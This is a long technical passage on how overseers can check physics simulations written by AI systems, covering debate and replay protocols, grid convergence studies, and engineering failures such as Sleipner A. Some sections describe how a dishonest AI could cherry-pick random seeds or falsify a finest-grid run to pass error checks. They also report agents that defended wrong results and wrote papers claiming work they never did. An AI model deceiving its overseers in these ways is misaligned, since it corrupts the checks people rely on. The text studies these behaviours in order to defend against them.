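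In their protocol, one system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find the flaw, the prover can't do this reliably, and the estimator wins. An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ·ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

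This protocol seems a poor fit for replaying a simulation. A run is correct only if both of its halves are correct, which gives ρ = 2 at every level. Over 20 levels, the reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover falls to 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. The work needed to distinguish a reward from zero grows with the inverse square of the reward, so the estimator would need far more work than rerunning the million steps. The protocol is also unnecessary here, since two systems that can both run the program will find the first difference anyway. It looks more useful for the judgements around a simulation, such as whether several independent pieces of evidence support treating the wall as rigid, because that conclusion can still hold if one piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

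The evidence from real debates is still thin. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the experiments as "some evidence" that debate helps certain limited language models check the output of others.

### Random and chaotic simulations

Irving and colleagues warned that their bisection procedure works only for deterministic simulations. If each step includes random noise, a dishonest system can choose noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to an almost impossible result. For example, a particle that moves one unit left or right at random is typically about 10 units from its start after 100 steps. A system could claim that the particle moved right every time and ended up 100 units away. Each move has a probability of 1/2, so no single step looks wrong, but the probability of ending up that far away is about 10⁻³⁰.

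One remedy is to make the simulation deterministic by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers. Irving and colleagues doubted that AI systems could learn to debate such a simulation, especially a chaotic one, and left the problem open. This is less of a concern for a system that can run the program instead of having to predict its result. Donaghy and colleagues show how to make the random numbers easy to check, using a generator that computes each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. A judge could then replay step 700,000 without generating the numbers for earlier steps.

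But a system that chooses its own seed can try a thousand seeds and report the most favourable result. The 2023 protocol contains a way to prevent this. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the random number is the fractional part of their sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random if either side chooses at random and neither knows the other's number in advance. An overseer could choose a seed the same way. The AI system publishes a hash of its number combined with a long random string, the overseer announces a second number, and the system then reveals the first. One seed still gives only one possible outcome, so the quantity of interest should usually be an average over many seeds, which has its own sampling error.

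The same protocol covers steps whose probabilities are unknown, such as human judgements. The first system states the probability of each outcome, and if the second objects, the judge samples that step repeatedly. This works if small errors in the probabilities change the final answer by at most K times their size. The judge's work grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps (1,000 for a million steps).

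Even without random numbers, two honest systems simulating a chaotic flow on different hardware can end up with completely different results. If small differences double every 100 steps, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after roughly 5,300 steps. Bisection would then lead the judge to a step where the two systems had only rounded differently. The judge could allow a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ per step, but a dishonest system could use that allowance to push the flow in a chosen direction, and one such push would grow to about 1 after roughly 3,300 steps. Requiring exact reproducibility is therefore safer for chaotic flows.

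Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, offer a theoretical way to allow for rounding without giving a dishonest system this freedom. In their interactive proof, both sides calculate approximately. The verifier accepts an honest result whose error is below one threshold and, with high probability, rejects any result whose error is above a second, larger one. Das, Gupta and colleagues set the error allowed at each stage by working backward from the final check, so that a large error in the result can't shrink below the allowed levels along the way. The number of digits their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the computation's depth. In a simulation, depth grows with the number of time steps, so a million steps would need extremely long numbers.

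### Combining replay with an error estimate

Replay shows that the system carried out the discrete computation it declared, but not that the result is close to the solution of the continuous equations. In the test with the sine curve, an exact replay at h = 1/8 would reproduce the 1.30% error. Even the proof by Das and colleagues concerns the exact output of a finite computation, and for a simulation that output still includes the discretization error.

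An error estimate has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that the reported runs took place. Suppose the system changed only the bracket's finest-grid result, from 244 to 236 MPa. The observed order would rise from 0.55 to 1.93, and the extrapolated stress would fall from about 272 MPa to about 238, below the 250 MPa limit. With an error band of only ±2.2 MPa, the bracket would appear safe. The arithmetic would be correct and the observed order would be close to the formal one, so an overseer could detect the change only by checking the finest run.

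The two methods can cover each other's gaps. The following procedure is a proposal, and there seems to be no published trial of it on a physical simulation:

1. The system commits to the program, the grids, the time steps, the seed procedure, the quantity of interest and the formula for the error band.
2. The overseer chooses a manufactured problem that the system hasn't seen and tests the unchanged program on two or more grids.
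3. The system runs every grid in the plan and publishes hashes of the intermediate states as it goes.
4. The overseer reruns the coarsest grid in full. On the finer grids, the overseer replays random steps or lets a second AI system challenge the result.
5. The overseer computes the observed order and the error band from the runs that survive, and compares the band with the margin in the claim.

The fourth step takes little compute because the coarsest of three runs needs about 1/256 of the work of the finest, if each refinement halves the time step and the grid spacing in all three dimensions. For a steady problem, the overseer can skip the replay and instead substitute each solution into its discrete equations to check that it satisfies them.

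When a flux-based error bound exists, the overseer can check the bound instead and ignore how the run was done. Replay is most valuable when there is no such bound and the overseer has to infer the error from several runs.

People have tested most of the parts separately. Engineers have long used manufactured solutions and grid convergence studies on their own programs. Linghu and Wang reran AI-written solvers on changed problems, though only on small two-dimensional ones. Arun et al. and Donaghy et al. tested hashing and exact replay on neural networks, using software written to reproduce the networks' operations. A commercial flow solver would need similar changes before two companies running it could expect the same hash.

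## What happened when checks were applied to AI-written simulations?

The methods described so far mostly test whether a program solves its equations accurately. But when researchers examined simulations written by AI systems, most of the errors they found were in programs that ran, and often converged, but solved equations the user had not asked for. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, and one allows a rough estimate of how many wrong results a grid convergence study could have exposed.

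### Simulations that run but solve another problem

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, MooseBench, around MOOSE, an open-source finite-element program for coupled problems such as heat flow in a deforming solid. MooseBench contains 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, on topics including heat conduction, elasticity and flow through porous rock, each with an input file written by an expert. Each language model had one attempt at each input file, without being able to run it.

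Finite-element programs use an integrated version of the equations, called the weak form, which is a sum of terms. The verification method relies on MOOSE input files naming one object for each term, for example one for heat conduction and another for a heat source. The verifier looks up each object in a table to find the term it adds and the coefficient. It treats boundary and initial conditions in a similar way. The resulting list describes the whole problem, and the verifier compares it item by item with the list from the expert's file. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved, without running a solver or using a language model.

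The same physics can be written in different forms. For example, two conduction terms with coefficients 1 and 2 are equivalent to one with coefficient 3, so the verifier adds such terms before comparing. If a file contains an object missing from the table, the verifier leaves the affected items unresolved and never accepts the file.

To test the verifier, Song and colleagues altered the expert files in known ways. Of these changes, 962 left the physics the same, such as renaming a variable, and none of them changed the verdict. A plain comparison of objects and parameters would have raised 742 false alarms. Another 1,313 changes altered the physics, such as doubling a coefficient. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these and accepted none of the other 27. A mistake in the table could still go unnoticed, because the same table translates both files. As a partial check, the researchers solved some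 of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 files with unchanged physics gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 with altered physics gave a different one.

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Violated the expert specification | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
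| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The remaining files that ran had only unresolved items. The GPT-6 models also wrote down their intended specification before writing the file, but this did not prevent the errors. In the 180 faulty files from the first three models, the most common mistakes were wrong coefficients (104 files) and wrong boundary conditions (83). Only seven files had the right physics but the wrong domain or time span.

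These figures are not error rates for current agents, which can run a simulation, look at the result and revise it. Song and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models. The comparison is literal, so it counts an equivalent problem in other units as a violation. One revision of the benchmark also corrected 38 mistaken terms in 34 of the experts' files.

### Neat convergence to a wrong answer

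A grid convergence study can't detect a wrong coefficient. Suppose a user asks an AI system for the temperature u in a heated bar with conductivity 2, where −2u″ = π²·sin(πx) and both ends stay at zero, but the system leaves the conductivity at 1. The exact solution to the user's problem is sin(πx)/2, so the highest temperature should be 0.5.

The program then solves the same equation as in the earlier test with the sine curve. Grids with spacings of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 give peaks of 1.01295, 1.00322 and 1.00080. The observed order is 2.01, the extrapolated peak is 1.0000, and the grid convergence index gives a band of ±0.1%. These results all look excellent, but the answer is twice what it should be. Code verification would not reveal the mistake either.

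The residual can reveal the mistake if the overseer computes it from the requested equation. Putting u = sin(πx) into −2u″ gives 2π²·sin(πx), which is twice the heat source, so the residual is as large as the source itself. If the overseer used the conductivity from the AI system's own file, the residual would be close to zero and the check would miss the mistake.

### Feedback from a wrong specification

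In ordinary use there is no expert file to compare with, so Song and colleagues asked each model to extract a specification from the request. The verifier then compared the model's input file with this specification. The model had one chance to repair the file, given either the verifier's report, the solver's log, or just an instruction to review its own work. The researchers scored the repaired files from 0 to 1 against the expert specification.

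The verifier's report helped some models and harmed others. Compared with self-review, it raised the average score by 0.024 for GPT-6 Sol but lowered it by 0.037 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.048 for GPT-6 Luna. The harm came from errors in the extracted specification. For example, if the request gives a conductivity of 30, a model might copy it correctly into the input file but write 3 in its specification. The verifier then reports that the input file should contain 3 instead of 30, and the model changes the correct value to the wrong one. This happened in 28 of the 35 files that GPT-5.4 mini made worse after reading the report, and in none with self-review.

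Checking only whether the files ran would have missed the damage. After reading the report, GPT-5.4 produced 143 files that ran, compared with 138 after self-review, but their average score was lower.

To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected, in steps, the specifications that the three harmed models had extracted. The report's advantage over self-review grew at every step. Once every correctable error was fixed, all three models did better with the report than with self-review, by 0.012 to 0.047. GPT-5.4 had been among the harmed models even though its specifications were, on average, the most accurate of the seven models tested. An overseer should therefore approve the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions, as well as the discretization commitments, before the run.

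### A judge with five gates

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a system that screens both the problem and the result. One agent turns a written request into a structured specification, and another writes and runs the solver. Before the run, a third agent, the Judge, applies five gates:

- The units are consistent.
- The boundary and initial conditions fit the equations.
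- The problem has one stable solution, and the time step is small enough for the scheme.
- The specification describes the right type of problem.
- The computer can afford the resolution that the target accuracy requires.

After the run, the Judge computes residuals and checks the results against conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits, such as the rule that a concentration can't be negative. It can send the work back up to three times, or reject the problem.

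Yang tested the system on 134 cases. Twelve were development problems used to design the checks, 72 came from outside scientists, and 50 were adversarial inputs meant to provoke failures. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) failed silently, meaning the system returned a plausible but wrong answer without a warning. The five gates reduced this to 8 cases, and the checks after the run reduced it to 2, or 1.5%. These percentages depend on the mix of cases, so they don't predict how often ordinary requests would fail.

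The 72 outside tasks provide better evidence. Twelve scientists from twelve institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved. The system succeeded on 64 of them (89%), compared with 38 (53%) without the Judge. Of the other eight, the Judge correctly rejected three as ill-posed and rejected two for ambiguous wording. Two more ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer. The Judge made the largest difference on the 24 hardest tasks, where it raised successes from 7 to 19. The third gate mattered most, and removing it alone reduced the total from 64 to 50.

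Both remaining silent failures occurred near bifurcations, where one solution splits into several. For example, a straight column under a growing load reaches a point where it can stay straight or bow to either side. In one failure, a buckling problem, the system returned the symmetric solution and missed the bowing. In the other, a flow problem, it returned a solution on the wrong branch. Near a bifurcation, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the solution, so an error bound becomes useless. Yang suggests rerunning the simulation with slightly different parameters to detect these points, but has not tested this.

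Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system. Yang acknowledges the conflict of interest and reports several safeguards. A coordinator with no ties to the company collected all 72 tasks before any ran, and Yang finalized the analysis protocol more than three weeks before the first run but did not register it publicly. The scientists compared the results with their own solutions, and the code and logs are public. Three outside researchers reproduced the results, but only for the 12 development problems.

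The paper is also inconsistent. It reports a silent-failure rate of 1.5%, but its list of adversarial inputs shows three failures that the final checks missed, which would make the rate 2.2%. The underlying model is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement. The large improvement on the outside tasks is therefore more credible than the exact silent-failure rate.

### Is the "certified" bound a bound?

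Yang describes the successful results as having "certified error bounds". The underlying formula splits the calculation into steps:

total error ≤ sum over all steps k of L_k·C_k·h_k^q_k

Here h_k is the grid spacing or time step used in step k, C_k and the power q_k describe how that step's error depends on h_k, and L_k is the most that later steps can magnify that error. The inequality holds if these constants are correct. Yang's proof assumes they are finite but doesn't show how to compute them for a particular problem.

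For the bracket, a textbook order of 2 predicts that going from 4 mm blocks to 1 mm blocks divides the error by 16. The three runs gave an observed order of only 0.55, which means the error is divided by about 2.1. A formula that uses the textbook order would therefore overstate the accuracy.

The checks after the run can't compensate for unknown constants, because neither a small residual nor a balance of forces shows that the grid is fine enough. Repeating the simulation on a finer grid would test the discretization error directly, but none of the checks Yang describes does this.

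Yang's own results add to the doubt. The Judge accepted a problem with a nearly incompressible material, but the solution suffered from locking, in which the finite elements behave far too stiffly. In a group of ten adversarial inputs, three results met the error bound but were qualitatively wrong, for instance by missing a change of symmetry.

Yang's claim that the checks after the run certify the bound is also hard to reconcile with the tables. Removing those checks left the number of "bounded" results unchanged at 64. In one table, the system without any gates still has bounded results on an average of 6.8 of the 12 development problems, but in another it has none. An overseer should therefore treat these figures as error estimates that have passed some plausibility checks. The checks are useful for rejecting bad runs, but they don't guarantee that the runs that pass are accurate.

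### An agent that defended its mistakes

In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used AI assistants (GPT-5.4, later GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6) to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the simulated process, methane flows through a hot tube and deposits carbon on copper foil. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, no run converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, from the temperature field to the surface reactions, and set a numerical criterion for each stage in advance.

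The staged runs converged, but some had the wrong physics. Chiang and He call such a run a false summit. In the first example, both assistants left the gas density ρ out of the term for methane carried by the flow. They wrote ∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY), where u is the velocity and Y is the methane fraction. The omission matters because the gas heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so its density falls by a factor of about four and the flow speeds up.

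In a steady flow, conservation of mass requires ∇·(ρu) = 0. A uniform methane fraction Y then gives ∇·(ρuY) = Y·∇·(ρu) = 0, so no methane disappears. Without the density ρ, the term becomes Y·∇·u, which is positive where the gas speeds up and removes methane from the computed flow. This loss looked like consumption by graphene growth. An attempt to suppress the effect made it worse, and methane in the heated zone fell to about 27% of its inlet value.

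Refining the grid would only have given a more precise value for this false loss. Switching off the surface reactions exposes the loss, because the methane fraction should then be nearly uniform. With the corrected equation, the methane fractions at the inlet and outlet differed by less than 0.01%.

The second example concerns how fast graphene covers the copper. New carbon can attach only to the bare part of the surface, so growth should slow as the surface fills. Claude first left out the factor that describes this, then added it but inverted the formula for the gas density. As a result, the simulated surface was 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was accurate almost to machine precision.

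Across three revisions, Claude defended the wrong results by citing the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed of transport. When the researcher objected, the explanations became more detailed but no more correct. The researcher could have ruled out the result by dividing the number of surface sites per unit area by the deposition rate, which gives a time scale on the order of 100 seconds. The episode shows that an overseer can't count an agent's explanation of its own result as independent evidence.

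An error in an input value lasted even longer. GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 metres per second, and the value stayed wrong for thirteen more prompts because that stage's criterion tested only the shape of the flow. This value was also easy to check by hand. The inflow is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. The tube's low pressure increases the gas's volume by a factor of 950, and warming it to 300 kelvin increases it by a further factor of 1.1. Dividing by 60 seconds and by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 345 centimetres per second, or 3.45 metres per second.

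Adding published constraints to the prompts prevented many errors, but the coverage mistakes happened even with those constraints. Chiang and He recommend doing the grid convergence study near the end, after the physical tests, which makes sense because refining a wrong model wastes effort. Their evidence comes from one reactor and one researcher, who also classified the failures.

### Automated tests of physics and refinement

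Some of these physical tests can run automatically. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a system of six agents that writes and runs MOOSE simulations of the microscopic structure of metals. One agent, the Skeptic, tries to refute each finished result using conservation laws, limiting cases and scaling relations.

The main test problem was the growth of crystal grains in copper. Larger grains absorb smaller ones, and in two dimensions the number of grains N should follow

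1/N − 1/N₀ = k·t

where N₀ is the initial number, t is the time and k is a constant. Plotting 1/N against time should therefore give a straight line. The system wrote valid input files for all 25 tasks, and 19 runs finished with measurable growth. Of these, 15 fitted the line well enough and survived the Skeptic's tests. The other four would have counted as successes if the researchers had checked only for completed runs with growing grains. Manna and colleagues traced the failures to two defects in the part that generates the input files.

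They also ran 1,000 simulations to recover the activation energy, which determines how strongly growth depends on temperature. The input value was 0.230 electronvolts, and they recovered 0.228 after correcting for the limited size of the samples. This is a good consistency check, but neither test would detect grain boundaries that move twice as fast as requested at every temperature. The constant k would double, but the line would stay straight and the activation energy would not change.

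Manna and colleagues also compared the whole system with a single model on eight tasks. In repeated trials, the single model succeeded on three to seven of them, while the system succeeded on all eight every time. The researchers did not attribute this difference to the Skeptic alone.

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes an automated refinement test. In 24 of its tasks, language models write Python programs that solve stated equations, mostly for fluid flow. A program succeeds only if it runs, its result is close enough to a reference solution, and its error shrinks when the grid and time step are refined. The best model succeeded on 14% of the tasks. That figure combines all three requirements, so it doesn't show how often convergence was the problem. The models tested date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

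The accuracy and convergence requirements are looser than they sound. The accuracy limit is 10% of the mean squared value, which allows a typical error of 32% (the square root of 0.1). The convergence test checks only whether the error falls, not how fast, so it would miss the earlier bug that took the source term from the wrong grid point.

Even a program with a wrong coefficient can pass, because its total error can still fall as the grid is refined. Suppose the coefficient causes an error of 5%, and the discretization adds 8% on the coarse grid and 2% on the fine one. The total falls from 13% to 7%, but no refinement can bring it below 5%. Somasekharan and colleagues could compute errors of this kind because they had reference solutions, which an overseer of a new simulation usually lacks.

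### Reports that don't match the work

A convergence study supports a reported result only if it tested the same program that produced the result. An agent might refine the grid in a small, clean version of the solver and then use another version for the final run. The observed order would be real for the first version, but it would not show how accurate the final number is.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured more generally how often agents' reports fail to match their work. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 open research problems that an agent could pursue by computation alone. For each problem, nine agents each received a published paper with its code and data, and had to produce a follow-up paper with their own code and logs. The instructions stated the conditions the work had to meet.

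None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons for failing it were that the paper reported work the agent had never done, did not match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed.

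The check was strict, because a submission failed if any one item failed. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, which may have biased the results towards its own submissions. The problems ranged from quantum computing to the study of colour perception, so 114 out of 135 is not an error rate for engineering simulations. Still, discrepancies of this kind would invalidate any error estimate that relies on the agent's account of its runs. To rule them out, an overseer would need a record that ties the convergence study and the reported result to the same program, such as a hash of its code.

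### How many of the errors could a grid study have caught?

The best data come from Song and colleagues, who ran the 294 files that the first three models wrote for 98 of the requests. Of these, 120 finished and gave a solution that could be compared with the expert's. Nine of those 120 had only unresolved items.

| Verdict on the equations | Comparable solutions | Off by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
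| Violated the specification | 63 | 56 |
| Passed every check | 48 | 6 |

Of the solutions with a clear verdict, 62 were off by more than 1%, and 56 of those (90%) came from files that described the wrong problem. The median error across the 63 violating files was 193%. A grid convergence study would not have revealed that the equations were wrong.

A grid study could have caught at most six of the 62 errors (10%). Four of those solutions were off by 1–3%. The other two were off by about 100% because the solution changed steeply within a layer about 0.3 mm wide, while the grids had spacings of 1 to 5 mm. The models' grids were finer than the experts', but both were too coarse to resolve the layer. Refining them would have exposed the two models' errors and shown that the experts' solutions were also unreliable. A grid study could therefore have caught between 3% and 10% of the errors.

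This range may be too low for other work. If the expert and the model both used grids that were slightly too coarse, their solutions could agree and hide the error. Nearly half of the benchmark concerns heat conduction, which often has smooth solutions, whereas turbulent flows and sharp corners are much harder to resolve. The share should also rise as AI systems get better at choosing the right equations, because discretization errors will then make up more of the remaining errors.

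The other studies give no comparable figure. In Yang's tests, removing the gate for stability and well-posedness led to 14 fewer successes out of 72. Some of those failures may have come from time steps that were too large, which rerunning with smaller steps would often reveal. But the gate also screens out problems without a unique solution. The main errors that Chiang and He describe came from wrong equations and input values.

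For requests like those in MooseBench, an overseer should therefore compare the equations with the request before refining the grid. This comparison can't replace a grid study, because the two solutions that were off by about 100% had passed every check of their equations.

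## When do these checks mislead on honest work?

Every check described so far rests on an assumption about the problem, and an honest engineer or AI system can break that assumption without noticing. In MooseBench, for example, some of the experts' own grids were too coarse to resolve a thin layer. Only some of these errors leave a trace that an overseer can see.

### Grids that are too coarse

Suppose a result depends on the grid spacing h as f(h) = 10 + 0.3h − 0.1h², so the exact value is 10. Spacings of 2 and 1 both give 10.2. The result doesn't change between the runs, so the grid convergence index is zero, yet the true error is 2%. The two error terms are +0.6 and −0.4 on the coarser grid and +0.3 and −0.1 on the finer one, and both pairs happen to add to 0.2.

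A third run at a coarser or finer spacing reveals the coincidence. A spacing of 4 gives 9.6, so as the grid is refined the result changes by 0.6 and then not at all, and the formula for the observed order divides by zero. A spacing of 0.5 gives 10.125, so the result stays the same and then changes, whereas the changes in a converging series should shrink.

Three grids can mislead as well. Spacings of 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6 give 9.784, 10.144 and 10.224, which looks like steady convergence. With a safety factor of 1.25, the index gives a band of ±0.03 around the finest-grid result. But the correct value is 10, so the true error is 0.22, and the extrapolated value of 10.247 is even further off. The only warning is that the observed order is 3.7, while the formal order is 1. Xing and Stern's factor, which grows steeply when the observed order exceeds the formal order, widens the band to ±1.05.

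The asymptotic range starts at much finer spacings. The observed order is 0.42 for spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Halving all three spacings raises it to 0.78, and halving them again raises it to 0.90.

Phillips and Roy point out that a few badly resolved points on a real grid can spoil the observed order throughout a flow, even far away at the quantity of interest, because the flow carries their error along. A second-order scheme also becomes first order at a shock, and its order falls to 2/3 at a jump that drifts with the flow. An observed order of 0.67 can therefore be correct, and the mistake may be in the order the AI system stated beforehand.

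### The Sleipner A platform

A coarse grid contributed to the loss of the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform in August 1991. Norwegian Contractors was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger. The base consisted of 24 large cells, and where three cells met, they enclosed a narrow triangular space called a tricell. Seawater filled the tricells and pressed on their walls. One wall gave way, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the wall failed under the pressure of about 65 metres of water and that the total loss was about $700 million.

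The wall failed in shear, meaning one part of it slid past the next. Wackers reports in *Resonating Cultures* (2004) that, according to recalculations made after the accident, the finite-element analysis had understated the shear force by about 43%. The true force was thus about 1.75 times the computed one. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a reanalysis for simulation engineers, gives a similar figure of 45%.

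Wackers traces the grid to a series of reasonable decisions. The designers had thinned the walls to save weight and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They shortened these walls by filling in the sharp corners, which also cut the number of elements in each wall from six to four. Some elements were skewed by 13° and 26°, but according to the team's handbook, results would be good up to 45°. An outside reviewer worried about irregular elements, and two consultants checked them all, but the team left those in the tricells unchanged. The company approved the design in its reviews, as did the outside reviewer and the client, Statoil.

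Most published accounts blame fundamental errors. Wackers argues that the engineers made no error by the standards of their time and that the mistake looks obvious only in hindsight. Either way, the handbook limit falsely reassured the reviewers. It described element shapes in general, but a grid's accuracy also depends on the quantity the engineer reads from it.

NAFEMS repeated the calculation with distorted elements like those in the original grid. The shear force was off by 48% at the point where the program evaluated the stress. Using that value for the end of the wall, where the shear is greatest, gave an error of 62%. Refining the grid would eventually have revealed the problem, but not at once. In a simplified model of one wall with two elements along each edge, the bending moment calculated from the stresses was a third of the correct value. On one side of the section, the error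 was larger with four elements along each edge than with two. It took 32 elements along each edge to get within 5% of the correct value.

A much quicker check was available from a single run. By symmetry, each end of the wall carries half the water load, however stiff the wall is. The forces that the finite-element program computes at the grid points match this on any grid, but the stresses inside the elements match it closely only when the grid is fine enough. An overseer can therefore calculate the shear once from the forces and once from the stresses, and a large gap between the two results means that the grid is too coarse for the stresses to be accurate.

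The grid was only one cause. Collins and colleagues report that the design code's formula for the strength of the wall predicted failure at a depth of 120 metres, almost twice the actual depth. With the required safety margin, the wall had to withstand only 105 metres, so a better grid alone might not have saved the platform. The software also selected the critical places for engineers to check by hand, but it never selected the ends of the tricell walls because it understated the shear and overstated the strength. The engineers designed the replacement by hand, without waiting for new computer results.

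### Convergence to the wrong answer

Sometimes the results from a series of grids converge at a plausible order to the wrong number. The mathematician Ivo Babuška described a famous case in the early 1960s. A thin round plate carries an even load and rests on a support around its edge, where it is free to tilt. A program with straight-sided cells replaces the circle with a polygon. Finer grids give the polygon more sides and bring it closer to the circle, but the computed deflection approaches a value that is too small.

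The mistake arises at the edge. An edge that tilts freely carries no bending moment, which for a thin plate means

(curvature across the edge) + ν·(curvature along the edge) = 0

where ν is Poisson's ratio, about 0.3 for steel. Each side of the polygon is straight and can't sag, so the curvature along it is zero. The condition then makes the curvature across it zero too, and so is their plain sum. As the number of sides grows, this zero sum carries over to the circle. But a round edge that tilts does curve along its length, like the rim of a bowl, so the sum should not be zero there. The computed plate ends up with the edge condition for ν = 1.

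For a plate of radius R and bending stiffness D under a load q per unit area, the exact deflection at the centre is

(5 + ν)/(1 + ν) · qR⁴/(64D)

The first factor is 4.08 for ν = 0.3 but only 3 for ν = 1, so the computed deflection converges to a value 26% too low. Neither the observed order nor the residual reveals the error. An a posteriori bound would be correct for the polygon, but not for the plate with the curved edge. The overseer has to recognise the risk of using straight-sided cells to model a thin plate with a curved edge, and ask for a run with curved cells or a test against the formula.

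Shock waves give a similar problem, but one that an overseer can see. A standard test equation for shocks is ∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0. For smooth solutions, it is equivalent to ∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x = 0, which suggests the scheme

new u_i = u_i − (Δt/Δx)·u_i·(u_i − u_{i−1})

If u starts at 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the jump should move right at speed 1/2. To the left of the jump, the bracket is zero because neighbouring values are equal, and to the right, u_i is zero. The scheme therefore changes nothing, and the jump stays in place on every grid.

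A grid convergence study estimates the error here as exactly zero, and a test with a smooth manufactured solution confirms that the scheme is first order. Checking the balance of u reveals the mistake, because the equation has u flowing in from the left at a rate of 1/2, but the total in the simulation never grows. A conservative scheme subtracts (Δt/Δx)·(u_i²/2 − u_{i−1}²/2) instead, so whatever leaves one cell enters the next, and the jump moves correctly.

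Thomas Hou and Philippe LeFloch explained in 1994 that when a non-conservative scheme converges, its limit solves an equation with an extra source term at the shocks. The overseer also has to check the balance of the right quantity, because a scheme that conserved u² instead of u would move the jump at speed 2/3.

### Results with no single limit

Changing the grid disturbs a chaotic flow just as a rounding difference does, so the velocity at one point after a long time doesn't converge on any practical grid. Averages over time often do, but they have sampling error. Suppose the drag on a car fluctuates by 10% around its mean and the simulation covers 400 independent stretches of time. The average is then uncertain by 10%/√400 = 0.5%, and the difference between two such averages by 0.7%. If the averages from two grids differ by 0.6%, the overseer can't tell whether the grid had any effect,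 and an observed order calculated from three such averages is mostly noise.

A useful test is to repeat the coarse-grid run from a slightly different starting state. If the results differ as much between repeats as between grids, the system needs longer runs before a finer grid. Halving the sampling error takes a run four times as long.

Grid convergence checks can also mislead in large-eddy simulation, which computes the large swirls in a turbulent flow and models the effect of those too small for the grid. The usual version ties the model's cutoff to the grid spacing, so refining the grid also changes the equations. Errors from the model and the grid may cancel on a coarse grid, so a finer grid can give a worse average. To separate these errors, an engineer can fix the cutoff at, say, 5 mm and refine only the grid. The averages should then converge to the answer for that cutoff. Repeating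 the series with another cutoff shows how much the model affects the result. An AI system that uses this method should commit to the cutoff as well as the grid.

For fluids without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations, the details may never settle as the grid is refined, even over a short simulated time. When two layers of gas slide past each other, the boundary between them rolls up into vortices. In a study published in 2017, Fjordholm, Mishra, Tadmor and colleagues found that finer grids kept adding smaller vortices and that the difference between successive runs did not shrink. They then ran many simulations, each with a slightly different random disturbance of the boundary, and found that the mean and variance over the runs did converge.

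The answer to such a problem is a probability distribution at each point, and an overseer can ask whether that distribution changes under refinement. The mean alone is not enough, because if half the runs give 0 and half give 2, the mean is 1, a value that never occurs. The system also has to state how it chose the disturbances, because they are now part of the problem.

Grid studies mislead in another way at bifurcations, where Yang found both of the remaining silent failures. The straight solution for an overloaded column satisfies the equations on every grid, so its residual is zero and refining the grid doesn't change it, but a real column would bow at the slightest sideways push.

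The grid can also determine which solution appears. Standard finite elements make a column slightly too stiff, so they overstate the load at which it buckles. Suppose the applied load is 0.5% above the true buckling load. The computed column stays straight on a coarse grid that overstates the buckling load by 1% but bows on a finer grid that overstates it by 0.25%, so the computed deflection jumps from one grid to the next.

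The buckling load converges smoothly, so it is a better quantity of interest than the deflection. To detect an unstable solution, the program can also calculate how strongly the column resists its easiest sideways movement. If that resistance is negative, the real column will leave the computed position.

### Estimators that miss large errors

Rubber hardly changes volume when squeezed. For such materials, Poisson's ratio is close to 0.5, and the ratio 2ν/(1 − 2ν) measures how strongly they resist a change of volume compared with a change of shape. It is 1.5 for steel but 4,999 for a material with ν = 0.4999. Simple elements can't bend without changing volume a little, so on a coarse grid they hardly move. Yang's Judge failed to detect this effect, which is called locking.

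A simplified formula shows the effect:

computed displacement / true displacement = 1/(1 + 4,999·h²)

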